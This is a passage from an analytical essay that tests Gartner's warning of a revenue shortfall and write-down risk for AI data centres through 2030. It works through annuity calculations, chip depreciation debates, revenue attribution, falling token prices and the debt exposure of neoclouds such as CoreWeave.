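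This comparison is rough because chips can become more expensive, which raises the price of a gigawatt, and providers can put new chips into old buildings without a new grid connection. Still, if JLL is right about power, Gartner's projected spending will be hard to reach. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, reported a delay at one 1.3-gigawatt data centre, whose grid connection had "hit the reset button".

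But forecasters have known about these delays for some time and have kept raising their numbers. In October 2025 Bain (2025) warned of scarce power and late construction. With some delays already assumed, it expected demand for data-centre capacity to double to 163 gigawatts by 2030, an increase of about 80 gigawatts. Eleven months later it expected an increase of nearly 150. Dell'Oro raised its forecast from $1.7 trillion to over $3 trillion in seven months. A prediction in 2025 that shortages would hold spending to the forecasts of the time would have been wrong. But Dell'Oro raised its forecast partly because cloud companies had raised their spending plans, so it would presumably lower the forecast if they cut those plans.

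A shortage of chips, by contrast, can push spending up. Converge Digest reported that higher memory prices were raising the cost of servers while the four largest American cloud companies increased their data-centre capex by 78% in the first quarter of 2026. When prices rise, a company can spend its full budget and end up with less computing power to rent out than it planned. That hurts its return more than a cut in spending would, unless scarcity also lets it charge customers more.

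Some providers may run short of money long before others. Dell'Oro expects capex to grow fastest among AI model builders and neoclouds, at nearly 60% a year, or tenfold over five years. Even rich companies have turned to unusual forms of debt. According to IEEE ComSoc, Meta raised $27 billion through off-balance-sheet bonds, paying about one percentage point more than it would have for ordinary borrowing. Rajiv Jain of the investment firm GQG Partners observed that late in a boom, companies tend to set up separate entities to hold their debts. If lenders pull back, neoclouds will have to cut spending before hyperscalers, which can keep building from their profits.

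### What a cut in spending would change

Gartner's condition already allows for a cut in spending, which could greatly reduce the exposure. In the earlier example with five-year assets, providers raised spending to $1.5 trillion a year after 2026 and ended 2030 with a book value of about $3.7 trillion. If they held spending at $1 trillion a year instead, the book value would be $2.5 trillion, too little for a $3.5 trillion write-down. Longer-lived buildings would raise both book values, but the difference between them would remain.

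The timing of the spending matters even more than the total. In the same example, equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 makes up $2.4 trillion of the $3.7 trillion, and providers had paid for none of it when Gartner published its warning. They may have signed leases and power contracts that are expensive to leave, but they can avoid most of the exposure by changing their plans before 2029.

A spending cut would not in itself protect what providers had already bought, though, and the risk to those assets would depend on the reason for the cut. If a lack of power slows construction while customers still want more computing, owners of working data centres can raise their rents, and their assets become safer. If providers cut because customers are not paying enough, they have less money at risk, but a loss on their remaining assets is more likely. A company that abandons a half-finished data centre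 may also have to write it down at once, years before Gartner's date.

Providers also have a reason not to cut back alone. A company that stops building while its rivals continue may lose customers to them while barely changing the industry's capacity. If all providers held back, rents would be higher and every owner would gain, but each would then be tempted to build a little more.

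## Why Gartner says $8.5 trillion of revenue is needed

Gartner's spending forecast falls within the range of its rivals' forecasts, so the warning depends mainly on how much revenue that spending requires. Gartner says $8.5 trillion is needed through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital. Capital spending from 2026 to 2030 comes to about $7 trillion. If the $8.5 trillion has to cover all of it, about $1.5 trillion is left for financing costs and the return.

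Those last two items overlap. ROIC measures profit before interest, so a company pays its lenders out of the 12% return. Suppose it buys $100 of equipment and borrows $60 of the price at 9%. A 12% return brings in $12 in the first year, of which lenders take $5.40 and shareholders keep $6.60, or 16.5% of their $40. If the company had to earn the interest on top of the 12%, it would need a 17.4% return. Gartner may have avoided counting interest twice, perhaps by including only the interest that builds up before a data centre opens, but it does not explain in the release how it treated interest.

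The release also leaves out electricity, staff, repairs and tax. A proper ROIC calculation subtracts all of these from revenue, so Gartner's model presumably includes them. The release does not give a useful life or resale value for the equipment either.

### What $100 of equipment has to earn

The annuity formula, which banks also use for mortgages, turns a price, a useful life and a required return into a yearly sum:

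A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A is the net cash the asset must bring in each year, P is its price, r the required return and n its useful life in years. For $100 of equipment, a 12% return and five years, A is $27.74. In the first year, $12 of that is the return on the $100 and the other $15.74 repays part of the price. That leaves $84.26 invested, so the second year's return is $10.11 and the repayment is $17.63. The fifth payment repays the last of the price.

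Halving the return from 12% to 6% lowers what the equipment must earn each year by only 14%, to $23.74. The drop is small because the equipment is short-lived, so most of that sum, $20, goes to recovering the purchase price. At a 12% return over six years, the equipment must earn $24.32 a year.

Gartner may have used a stricter test. If "12% ROIC" means an annual profit of 12% of the original price, equipment that cost $100 must earn $32 a year, with $20 covering depreciation and $12 left as profit.

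Revenue has to be higher than net cash. With a 21% tax on profits, the US federal rate, the $27.74 becomes $29.80. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models, puts yearly maintenance at 3% of a chip's price, which raises the total to about $33 before electricity and staff. Under the paper's formula, a chip that is in use 70% of the time costs 43% more per useful hour than one that is always in use.

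The owner needs to earn less each year if the equipment has resale value or if some of the money goes on longer-lasting buildings. If the equipment can be sold for $20 after five years, the required yearly earnings fall from $27.74 to $24.59. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of an AI data centre's cost, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article on a possible "depreciation time bomb", *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. If the other third lasts twenty years, the data centre needs to earn about $23 a year for every $100 spent on it.

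One estimate suggests that owners could easily meet any of these thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compared the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with the on-demand rents that cloud companies quoted in October 2025, and found that a data centre would pay for itself in about a year. At that rate, it would generate more than three times the cash the formula requires. But these were list prices, and large customers on long contracts presumably pay much less. A one-year payback also seems inconsistent with CoreWeave's quarterly loss and the 1% return that D.A. Davidson's Gil Luria estimated for the company.

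### The cut-off at the end of 2030

Gartner's count stops at the end of 2030, so equipment bought at the start of that year has only one year to earn. To recover its price and a 12% annual return over five years, $100 of equipment should bring in $27.74 in 2030 and another $110.96 over the following four years. If the owner had to recover both by the end of 2030, the equipment would need to earn $112 in that one year.

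The table shows how much cash owners would need by that date if they could pay for each asset over its full life. It assumes, as before, that owners spend $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, and that they buy everything on the first day of the year. The last column compares the result with the $3.6 trillion of revenue that Gartner attributes to AI data centres.

| Useful life | Return | Yearly net cash per $100 | Needed by end of 2030 | Shortfall |
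|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12% | $41.63 | $6.9 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 5 years | 12% | $27.74 | $5.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 5 years | 6% | $23.74 | $4.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 6 years | 12% | $24.32 | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 6 years | 6% | $20.34 | $4.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

If the assets last five years and earn a 12% return, their owners need $5.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 and another $4.2 trillion later. The shortfall in 2030 would be $1.9 trillion, compared with $4.9 trillion on Gartner's figures. The 2030 cut-off could therefore account for about three-fifths of Gartner's revenue gap.

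These estimates are rough. If owners bought equipment evenly through the year, they would need about a sixth less by 2030, or $4.6 trillion in the five-year, 12% case. But some of the $3.6 trillion in revenue has to pay for electricity and staff. Every row still shows a shortfall, though its size depends heavily on assumptions Gartner has not published.

In the release, as Gibson reprinted it, Gartner does not expect the 12% return until the end of 2032 "at earliest", so the 2030 cut-off cannot be the only reason for the shortfall. This could mean that profit in 2032 alone will reach 12% of the capital then in use, in which case owners may already have scrapped their 2026 chips without recovering the cost. It could also mean that the return on everything invested since 2026 will reach 12%, in which case the missing revenue would only have arrived late. The first reading fits better with Gartner's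 other claim, that more than $4 trillion of assets could be exposed through 2032.

### Reconciling the three totals

The reconstruction below shows how the $8.5 trillion requirement, the $4.9 trillion revenue gap and the $3.5 trillion exposure fit together. It uses only the published totals, and Gartner may have worked differently.

If owners must recover all $7 trillion of capex by the end of 2030 and earn a 12% return each year on the capital in place at the start of that year, they need about $8.6 trillion under the spending pattern above. That capital is $1 trillion at the start of 2027, then $2.5 trillion, $4 trillion and $5.5 trillion at the start of the next three years, so the returns total $1.56 trillion. If spending instead grows steadily from year to year, owners need about $8.4 trillion. Gartner's figure of $8.5 trillion lies between the two.

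The $8.5 trillion could also come from owners paying for each asset over five years, which takes $5.5 trillion by 2030, and spending the remaining $3 trillion on running costs, tax and separate financing charges. Tax and maintenance at the rates given earlier would use about $1 trillion of that. Electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour would take another $0.3 trillion to $0.4 trillion, using Bain's construction cost per gigawatt to estimate how much power the sites need. That leaves more than $1.5 trillion for staff and financing, which is possible but seems high. The first method needs fewer assumptions and is more likely, but it makes the cut-off objection more serious because owners would have to recover the price of a data centre finished in 2030 within months.

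The first method also explains why the revenue gap is bigger than the write-down exposure. Of the $4.9 trillion in missing revenue, about $3.4 trillion is capital that owners would not have recovered by 2030, and the other $1.5 trillion is return and financing. Owners record what they paid for a data centre as an asset, but not the 12% they hoped to earn on it, so only the unrecovered capital can be written down. That $3.4 trillion is close to Gartner's "more than $3.5 trillion", and rounding could explain the difference, since the release gives capex as "nearly" $1 trillion in 2026 and revenue as "no more than" $3.6 trillion.

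This match is weak evidence, because there are so many published totals that other combinations come just as close. Gartner expects 58% of the required revenue to be missing, and 58% of the $6 trillion that providers will spend from 2027 is about $3.5 trillion. The same share of $7 trillion is about $4 trillion, which matches Gartner's exposure figure for 2032.

If Gartner did subtract revenue from capex, "exposed" would mean little more than "not yet paid back". A data centre that opened in October 2030 would count as exposed even if a reliable customer had leased all of it for the next ten years, although the future rent would let it pass either impairment test.

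The 2032 figure is also odd. Two more years of spending at the 2030 rate would add almost $4 trillion of new assets, but the exposure rises by only about half a trillion. Older assets must therefore drop out nearly as fast as new ones come in. Some would be fully depreciated by then, and others might have started to earn enough.

### How long AI chips stay useful

In the table, using three years or six matters more than using a 6% or a 12% return. By late 2025, investors and cloud companies were already arguing about how many years to use.

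Companies had been lengthening the useful lives of their servers for several years. The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Answers Michael Burry's Claims With Detailed Accounting* traced the changes through company filings. Alphabet went from three years in 2020 to six by 2023, Microsoft from three to six by 2022, and Oracle from five to six in 2024. DSHR's Blog (2025) gives Microsoft's starting point as four years. Amazon also reached six years in 2024, then cut some equipment back to five in 2025 because AI technology was developing faster. According to the blog, that cut reduced Amazon's operating profit for the year by $700 million. Amazon also took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). Meta lengthened its servers' useful lives in the same reporting season, from five years to five and a half.

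The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" in late 2025. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This would inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, according to Fortune (2025). Oracle declined to comment and Meta did not respond. Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* reported a further estimate that, if AI chips last two and a half years, the companies' assets would be overstated by $226 billion through 2028.

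Burry's $226 billion is about a fifteenth of Gartner's $3.5 trillion, though it covers fewer companies and stops two years earlier. The two warnings are also in tension, because faster depreciation leaves less book value to write down. In the spending example, assets that last six years would have a total book value of $4.25 trillion at the end of 2030, but assets that last three years would have only $2.25 trillion, which makes a $3.5 trillion write-down impossible. Someone who accepts Burry's short asset lives should therefore expect a bigger revenue shortfall than Gartner's critics do, but smaller write-downs.

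Nvidia, which sells the chips and does not have to depreciate them, gave the fullest reply. In November 2025 it sent stock analysts a point-by-point rebuttal, described in Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025). According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia argued that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that the A100, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that A100s were running at "full utilization", as Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* reported. Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

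Nvidia was right that the chips can physically last. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that Google and Microsoft had kept older Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years, and that operators at one research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of the chips a year. But Zeoli argued that a chip earns most of its money early, which no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects. If rents fall by 20% a year, $100 of equipment has to earn $39 in its first year to return 12% a year over five years, and it earns only $16 in its fifth.

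In 2026, however, rents for some older AI chips were rising, according to Carmen Li, the head of Silicon Data, which tracks those rents (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). In August Kress described Nvidia's computing power as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". The evidence from late 2025 was more mixed. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* reports that CoreWeave renewed a contract for H100s, chips then about three years old, at within 5% of the previous price, while some surveys found that on-demand rents for the same chip had fallen.

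The rise in rents weakens the case that chips stay useful for only two or three years, at least for chips already in use. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because a shortage raises rents on old chips and new supply can end the shortage. Kress expected supply to stay tight at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year, in January 2028. Most of the spending in Gartner's forecast comes after that. Duprey also warned that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

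Resale prices suggest that six years was a cautious assumption for the useful life of an A100. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building AI servers from discarded chips, collected eBay prices up to March 2026. By then a V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for $60, and an A100 that cost $12,000 in May 2020 sold for about $1,900. A company that bought that A100 at launch and depreciated it evenly over six years would have had it on its books at about $330. The chip may still have been worth less than its book value at some earlier point.

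Cooper thought the companies' estimates were defensible. A useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can choose different lives for similar servers without either being wrong. A company that sells its chips after three years should also subtract the resale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the difference. Cooper was more concerned that US rules, unlike international rules, do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately.

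The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal wrote in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip can be "depreciated sensibly and still be a bad investment". He made this argument after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software could keep old hardware productive for longer. If a chip is still busy after six years, its owner chose a reasonable useful life for it. But whether the owner earned 12% depends on the rent, which a rival can force down with newer chips that do the same work more cheaply.

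### Does a 12% return suit a hyperscaler?

Gartner applies the same 12% hurdle rate to all owners. That looks modest for a neocloud. Luria put CoreWeave's borrowing cost at about 9%, and shareholders, who get paid after lenders, will want more than that. The return an investment ought to earn depends on its own risk as well as on who pays for it. Hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply and pay for much of their building from profits, which suggests a lower rate. But if Microsoft builds a data centre as risky as CoreWeave's, its cheaper borrowing does not reduce that risk.

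A better reason to doubt the 12% is that hyperscalers often want something other than rent from their chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its AI assistant, before Azure cloud customers in July 2026, turning down rent to strengthen its own product. Rajgopal noted that Meta rents no computing power to outsiders and uses some of its chips to rank advertisements, so much of their return comes as advertising income.

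Such benefits can turn a bad investment into a good one. Suppose $100 of equipment brings in $20 a year for five years. The owner gets the $100 back but makes no profit. If the same equipment also stops a rival from taking $10 a year of advertising profit, the owner is $30 a year better off than without it, a return of about 15%. Gartner's test would leave out the extra $10 a year unless its forecast credits that income to the data centre.

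Accepting a lower return helps much less. Even with a return of zero and five-year asset lives, and before running costs, owners would need between $3.3 trillion and $4 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, depending on when in the year they buy. That is about as much as all the revenue Gartner expects. A hyperscaler that expects to do well from its data centres must therefore think that Gartner's revenue forecast is too low, or that the spending protects profits elsewhere in its business.

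The second defence works better for one company than for the whole industry. If Google and Microsoft each spend $100 billion to stop the other from taking its customers, both may be right to do so and still end up with the same customers. Their combined income would then be no higher, but they would have $200 billion of equipment to pay for.

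## How much revenue AI data centres can expect

Gartner attributes no more than $3.6 trillion of customers' AI spending to data centres as revenue, compared with the required $8.5 trillion.

### Following a customer's money

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that reviews contracts. The start-up that sells it keeps $50 for its programmers, sales staff and profit, and pays the other $50 to the company whose AI model it uses. The model company keeps $20 and pays a neocloud $30 to use its chips. The three companies report revenue of $100, $50 and $30, or $180 in total, although the law firm spent only $100. That total counts the neocloud's $30 three times and the model company's $20 twice.

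Suppose a second law firm pays $80 for a similar product from a hyperscaler, which runs its own model on its own chips. The hyperscaler reports the $80 as revenue once. Most of that pays for software and sales, and renting the same chips from a neocloud would have cost $24.

| | Start-up's product | Hyperscaler's product | Total | Share of what customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $100 | $80 | $180 | 100% |
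| All companies' revenue added together | $180 | $80 | $260 | 144% |
| Customers' money that goes first to an infrastructure owner | $0 | $80 | $80 | 44% |
| Revenue credited to data centres | $30 | $24 | $54 | 30% |

These invented prices show how two of Gartner's figures can both be right. Infrastructure owners receive "less than half" of AI revenue (Gibson's reprint of the release), and at most 30% of AI revenue counts towards their investment (Hong's article). In the example, the hyperscaler takes 44% of customers' money, but only 30% pays for the use of data centres.

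The most important part of Gartner's unpublished rule is how it treats rent, because asset-light companies still pay to rent chips. If Gartner left that rent out, the data centres in the example would get $24 instead of $54, and Gartner's forecast would be far too low.

### Is the $4.4 trillion a yearly figure?

Thirty per cent of the $4.4 trillion in AI revenue that Hong reported "by 2030" is $1.3 trillion, much less than $3.6 trillion. The figures are consistent only if the $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone.

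Gartner's later forecasts support that reading. In November, Gartner predicted that AI spending would grow 47.5% in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* gave more exact totals. Excluding infrastructure ($1.56 trillion in 2026 and $2.4 trillion in 2027), spending on software, services and other products comes to about $1.18 trillion in 2026 and $1.65 trillion in 2027, or $2.8 trillion over the two years. If $4.4 trillion were the total through 2030, only $1.6 trillion would be left for 2028 to 2030 combined, less than Gartner expects in 2027 alone.

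The $4.4 trillion figure fits well if it is yearly. Spending outside infrastructure grows 40% in 2027 and would have to grow 39% a year after that to reach $4.4 trillion in 2030. This spending would then total about $12.7 trillion over the five years from 2026, and $3.6 trillion is 28% of that, which matches "no more than 30%".

One of Gartner's other forecasts fits the yearly reading less well. In August Gartner put all AI spending in 2030 at $5.6 trillion, and in May it had expected infrastructure to take more than 45% of spending for several years. Together these forecasts leave at most $3.1 trillion for everything else in 2030. Gartner may have raised its forecast since August, or the $4.4 trillion may include devices, which its spending forecasts count as infrastructure. If the 2030 figure were $3.1 trillion, the five-year total would be about $10.4 trillion and $3.6 trillion would be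 34% of it, so the yearly reading would still fit better than the cumulative one.

### Why the share matters as much as the total

Gartner forecasts far more total AI revenue than Bain, which expects existing products to bring in at most $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Hart cited two more forecasts for 2030. ABI Research expects $467 billion for AI software, and MarketsandMarkets expects over $1.8 trillion for the whole AI market. Hart argued that both fall well below the revenue needed to justify the build-out, but this compares one year's revenue with the amount required over five years.

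Gartner's total is larger partly because it defines AI revenue more broadly. It put AI software spending at $453 billion for 2026, almost as much as ABI Research expects in 2030. When a software company adds an AI assistant to a product that customers already buy, a forecaster can count the whole price as AI revenue or only the increase. Lovelock compared AI to table salt that companies sprinkle into their existing business, according to 东方财富网. A broader definition reduces the share of AI revenue that pays for chips, so Gartner's low percentage doesn't show that data centres get a bad deal.

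The 30% is also an average across very different products. In Gartner's May forecast, services made up half of the 2026 spending outside infrastructure. If data centres received 5% of the spending on services and 55% of the rest, for example, their overall share would be 30%. That share should rise if software grows faster than services, as Gartner expects in 2027, when it forecasts growth of 42% for software and 29.5% for services.

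If data centres received a higher share of the $12.7 trillion, such as 43%, they would earn $5.5 trillion. In the earlier example, that is enough for each asset to pay for itself and return 12% over a five-year life. To meet Gartner's $8.5 trillion requirement, they would need 67%, which is implausible while so much of the money goes to consultants and software companies.

Gartner's forecast for rented AI computing also looks small beside the $3.6 trillion of attributable revenue. If spending on AI-optimised IaaS grows steadily between Gartner's figures for 2027 and 2030, it will total about half a trillion dollars from 2026 through 2030, or 14% of that revenue. In the law-firm example, rent supplies more than half of what data centres earn, because the asset-light start-up receives more of the customers' money than the hyperscaler does. If asset-light companies take most AI revenue, as Sommer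 expects, they should be paying more rent than Gartner forecasts. Gartner may put their largest contracts in another category, or it may be undercounting them.

### Signs that demand is weak

Technology shares fell in mid-October after analysts at Barclays estimated that businesses were spending just 5% of their IT budgets on AI. The analysts did not yet see "a meaningful AI inflection", according to Kobie. Server and storage makers had reported strong sales to businesses, which some investors took as a sign that companies were replacing old equipment to run AI. Barclays thought higher memory chip prices explained most of the strong sales. If a server's price rises by 30% because its memory costs more, the maker's revenue rises by 30% without the customer getting any more computing power.

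This is better evidence about Dell, HPE and NetApp, the companies Barclays downgraded, than about AI data centres. A business that buys an AI assistant from Microsoft may not need new servers of its own. Kobie reported the 5% without the method behind it, so it is also unclear whether Barclays included AI features bundled with ordinary software.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found gains in revenue per worker and profit margins at the largest technology companies, but not at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. The largest technology companies sell AI as well as use it, so their gains may come from customers' spending. The other companies matter more here because they will have to keep paying for AI. Hong linked to an August *Fortune* article whose headline reported that OpenAI's own research had found "no correlation" between AI use and revenue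 per employee. Neither finding rules out a benefit. A company that uses AI to answer customers faster may see no measurable gain if its competitors do the same, but it can't easily stop paying for AI.

Gartner's analysts had seen similar caution among customers. In Gartner's May forecast, Lovelock said that organisations had "limited appetite" for using AI to change their business and preferred small improvements, which made it hard for chief information officers to prove the money was well spent. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reported that by September businesses were hiring consultants less to transform their operations and more to help them use AI features in software they already had. Lovelock still expected AI services to be worth $1.2 trillion by 2030, but little of that would go to data centres.

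Five days after the October warning, Lovelock said the supply of computing power exceeded demand and that companies were giving much of it away through free versions of their products. This could be true even if, as Nvidia said in August, its chips were "fully utilized" in every cloud it served, because a chip is just as busy answering questions for free users as for paying customers. The rising rents for older chips are better evidence of demand than utilisation is, since someone is paying them. But a model company may be paying that rent with its investors' money to give its product away.

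### Signs that demand is strong

The clearest evidence on the other side is the revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. 东方财富网 reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and presented it as a slowdown, because growth had fallen from 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. These rates must be quarter-on-quarter, because 45% growth over a year would mean Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, far more than it was earning then. Revenue therefore rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. At 45% growth a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

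东方财富网 called Anthropic's third-quarter revenue small next to the more than $5 trillion that hyperscalers are expected to invest by 2030. It is small, but the article compares one company's sales over three months with a group of companies' investment over several years. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $67 billion a year without further growth.

That $67 billion is hard to reconcile with Gartner's forecasts. In November, Gartner expected the world to spend $51 billion on generative AI models in 2027, up 82% from an implied $28 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone made more than that $28 billion in the second and third quarters, if the reported growth rates are right. Gartner may count subscriptions and coding tools as software, in which case the money appears elsewhere in its forecast. Rented computing raises the same problem. If Anthropic spent half its revenue on renting chips,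 it would pay about $34 billion a year, nearly all of what Gartner had expected customers worldwide to spend on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026. Gartner's categories must be narrow, or its forecasts are out of date.

Anthropic's revenue differs from data-centre revenue because some of it pays for researchers and for training new models. Some customers also resell Claude inside their own products, so adding their revenue to Anthropic's would count the same money twice.

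Gartner itself found that use was growing faster than it had expected. Lovelock said in November that infrastructure spending was rising because customers increasingly needed to run models and because training had become heavier. Only the first of these reasons concerns customers. Gartner expects spending on AI-optimised servers to rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027. Rising server prices account for some of that increase. Server sales show how much AI providers are willing to spend, and IANS described the demand in September as preparation for "anticipated future workloads".

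Cloud companies point to their backlogs, the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. A backlog makes an owner's future income more certain, provided the customer can pay. Lovelock thought neoclouds had built much of their capacity to serve Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the resulting cash was not yet in proportion to the investment. Whether a model company can pay for a ten-year contract depends on its own sales and funding, and some of these companies also invest in one another. Backlogs can't be added to the model companies' revenue, because the model companies will use that revenue to pay for the contracts.

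Businesses may spend most on AI for programming. Gartner predicts that by 2028 AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner predicts AI use will become more expensive than human devs*). Developers are using more AI, and suppliers are switching from flat fees to charges based on use. If the prediction is right, a company with 100 developers on $100,000 each would pay over $10 million a year for AI. At $100,000 per developer, the $51 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on generative AI models in 2027 would cover only 510,000 developers. A share of IT budgets may also be the wrong measure of demand, because if AI does work that a company would otherwise pay people to do, part of the money can come from wages.

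### Cheaper models and heavier use

Running AI models is quickly getting cheaper. Gartner (2026) forecast in March that by 2030 a model with one trillion parameters, the internal values a model learns in training, will cost its provider over 90% less to run than in 2025. AI companies measure use in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. If the price of a token falls by 90%, a data centre has to sell ten times as many to keep its revenue level.

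Gartner does not expect providers to pass on all of these savings. It also expects token use to grow faster than costs fall, because software agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. An agent has to plan, check its results and correct mistakes, and it may also call on other agents. The most advanced agents cost 150 times as much per task as the simplest chatbot, according to CBINEWS's *AI推理越来越便宜，你的Agent却越来越贵* (2026), which summarised research by Sommer and a colleague. If the chatbot's answer costs one cent, the agent's work costs $1.50, which is expensive for looking up an address but cheap for work that would take a lawyer an hour.

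The table shows how fast data-centre revenue would have to grow to pass Gartner's limit. It starts from $335 billion in 2026, which is 28% of that year's $1.18 trillion, using the share calculated above. Growth in use is the yearly increase in tokens sold. The last two columns assume that prices fall at a steady rate between 2025 and 2030, by the full 90% in the first and by 70% in the second, as they might if providers kept some of the savings.

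| Revenue through 2030 | Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in 2030 | Growth in use if prices fall 90% | Growth in use if prices fall 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 trillion (Gartner's limit) | 39% | $1.2 trillion | 120% | 77% |
| $5.5 trillion (12% over five-year lives) | 62% | $2.3 trillion | 157% | 106% |
| $8.5 trillion (Gartner's requirement) | 88% | $4.1 trillion | 197% | 139% |

Gartner's limit is therefore too low if attributable revenue grows by more than about 39% a year from 2026 to 2030. With prices falling 90% over that period, use would have to more than double every year. If data centres earn $200 billion in 2026, revenue has to grow by 67% a year to pass the limit, but if they earn $500 billion, 18% is enough.

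Growth of 39% a year is well within reach at first. Gartner forecasts that spending on software will grow slightly faster than that in 2027, and spending on generative AI models more than twice as fast. Keeping that up for four years would be harder, as the numbers get larger. If businesses' AI spending started at Barclays' 5% of IT budgets and grew by 39% a year while those budgets stayed the same, it would take up 19% of them by 2030. At 88% a year it would take up 62%, so revenue on the scale of Gartner's $8.5 trillion would almost certainly have to come from wages, advertising and consumers as well as IT departments.

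Gartner's predictions about agents imply much faster growth than its revenue limit does. *AI inference costs set to soar* (Davison, 2026) reports Gartner's prediction that the cost of running a model for each agentic workflow, a job that an agent does from start to finish, will rise more than fivefold through 2028. CBINEWS gave the period as two years. A fivefold rise over two years would increase spending on these workflows by 124% a year, even if customers ran no more of them than before. If token costs fell at the rate Gartner forecast in March, each workflow would need more than twelve times as many tokens for its cost to rise that much.

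That money would come from software companies' profit margins or from their customers, and much of it would go to whoever runs the chips. Costs probably could not rise like this across a large part of the market while the data centres' share of revenue stayed below 30%. Both forecasts could be right if agents are still a small part of the market in 2028. Customers may also refuse to pay. Sommer and his colleague warned that costs would climb without a matching rise in value. They advised companies to send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it and to test the effect of token price changes before launching a product. If enough companies follow that advice, use will grow more slowly than Gartner's figures for agents suggest.

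Even if total revenue passes the limit, owners will not benefit equally, because the savings come from several sources. Better software can help all of them. If it lets every chip produce four times as many tokens, the price per token can fall by 75% without reducing a chip's hourly revenue, provided customers buy the extra tokens. Better chips help only the owners who buy them. If a new chip produces four times as many tokens for the same hourly cost and its owner cuts the price by 75%, an older chip has to match that price with a quarter of the output, so its hourly revenue falls by 75%. In its March forecast, Gartner modelled considerably higher costs for a mix of available chips than for the newest ones. Gartner also expects some of the savings to come from running models on customers' own devices, which would earn data centres nothing.

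## Investors, neoclouds and the market falls of October 2026

Gartner expects neoclouds to be among the AI data centre owners worst affected by any revenue shortfall. Shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell by about 15% on the day Gartner published the warning.

### Why neoclouds are so exposed

CoreWeave has around $50 billion of debt, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). That is well above the $35 billion in its June filing, perhaps because it has borrowed more since or because Reuters also counted leases. Analysts expect revenue of nearly $13 billion in 2026 and a loss of $2.13 billion. In August CoreWeave raised its capex plan for the year by $4 billion, to between $35 billion and $39 billion. That is about three times its expected revenue, whereas Bain assumed the industry could sustain capex of a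 quarter of revenue. Interest on $50 billion at 9%, the borrowing cost Luria estimated, would be $4.5 billion a year, more than a third of CoreWeave's expected revenue.

Debt makes a fall in chip rents much more dangerous. Suppose a hyperscaler and a neocloud each buy $100 of chips that last five years and bring in $27.74 a year after running costs, a 12% return. The hyperscaler pays from its profits. The neocloud borrows $80 at 9% and owes its lenders $20.57 a year. If competition then cuts that income by 30%, to $19.42 a year, the hyperscaler gets back $97 of its $100 over the five years. The neocloud earns less than it owes each year and defaults unless it finds money elsewhere.

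A 26% fall in income is enough to cause trouble for this neocloud. If it had borrowed at 15%, it would owe $23.87 a year, and a 14% fall would be enough.

Relying on hyperscalers as customers can make a neocloud's income less secure. Mike Dorosh, a Gartner analyst who wrote a favourable article about neoclouds for Computer Weekly in 2026, said hyperscalers were among their largest customers. Hyperscalers rent extra capacity when demand jumps or chips are scarce. Suppose a hyperscaler needs 110 units of computing power, owns 100 and rents ten from a neocloud. If its needs fall by about 9%, to 100, it no longer needs the neocloud. A long contract protects the neocloud only until it expires, and only if the customer can pay.

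Low prices are another weakness. Dorosh wrote that many neoclouds charge up to 60–70% less than hyperscalers for access to graphics processors. This attracts customers, but both kinds of company buy much the same chips. A hyperscaler that charges $10 an hour where a neocloud charges $4 therefore probably has room to cut its price. The neocloud has less room, particularly if it pays more to borrow. This may be what Gartner means by the "cost pressure" that it expects to push neoclouds to give up their independence.

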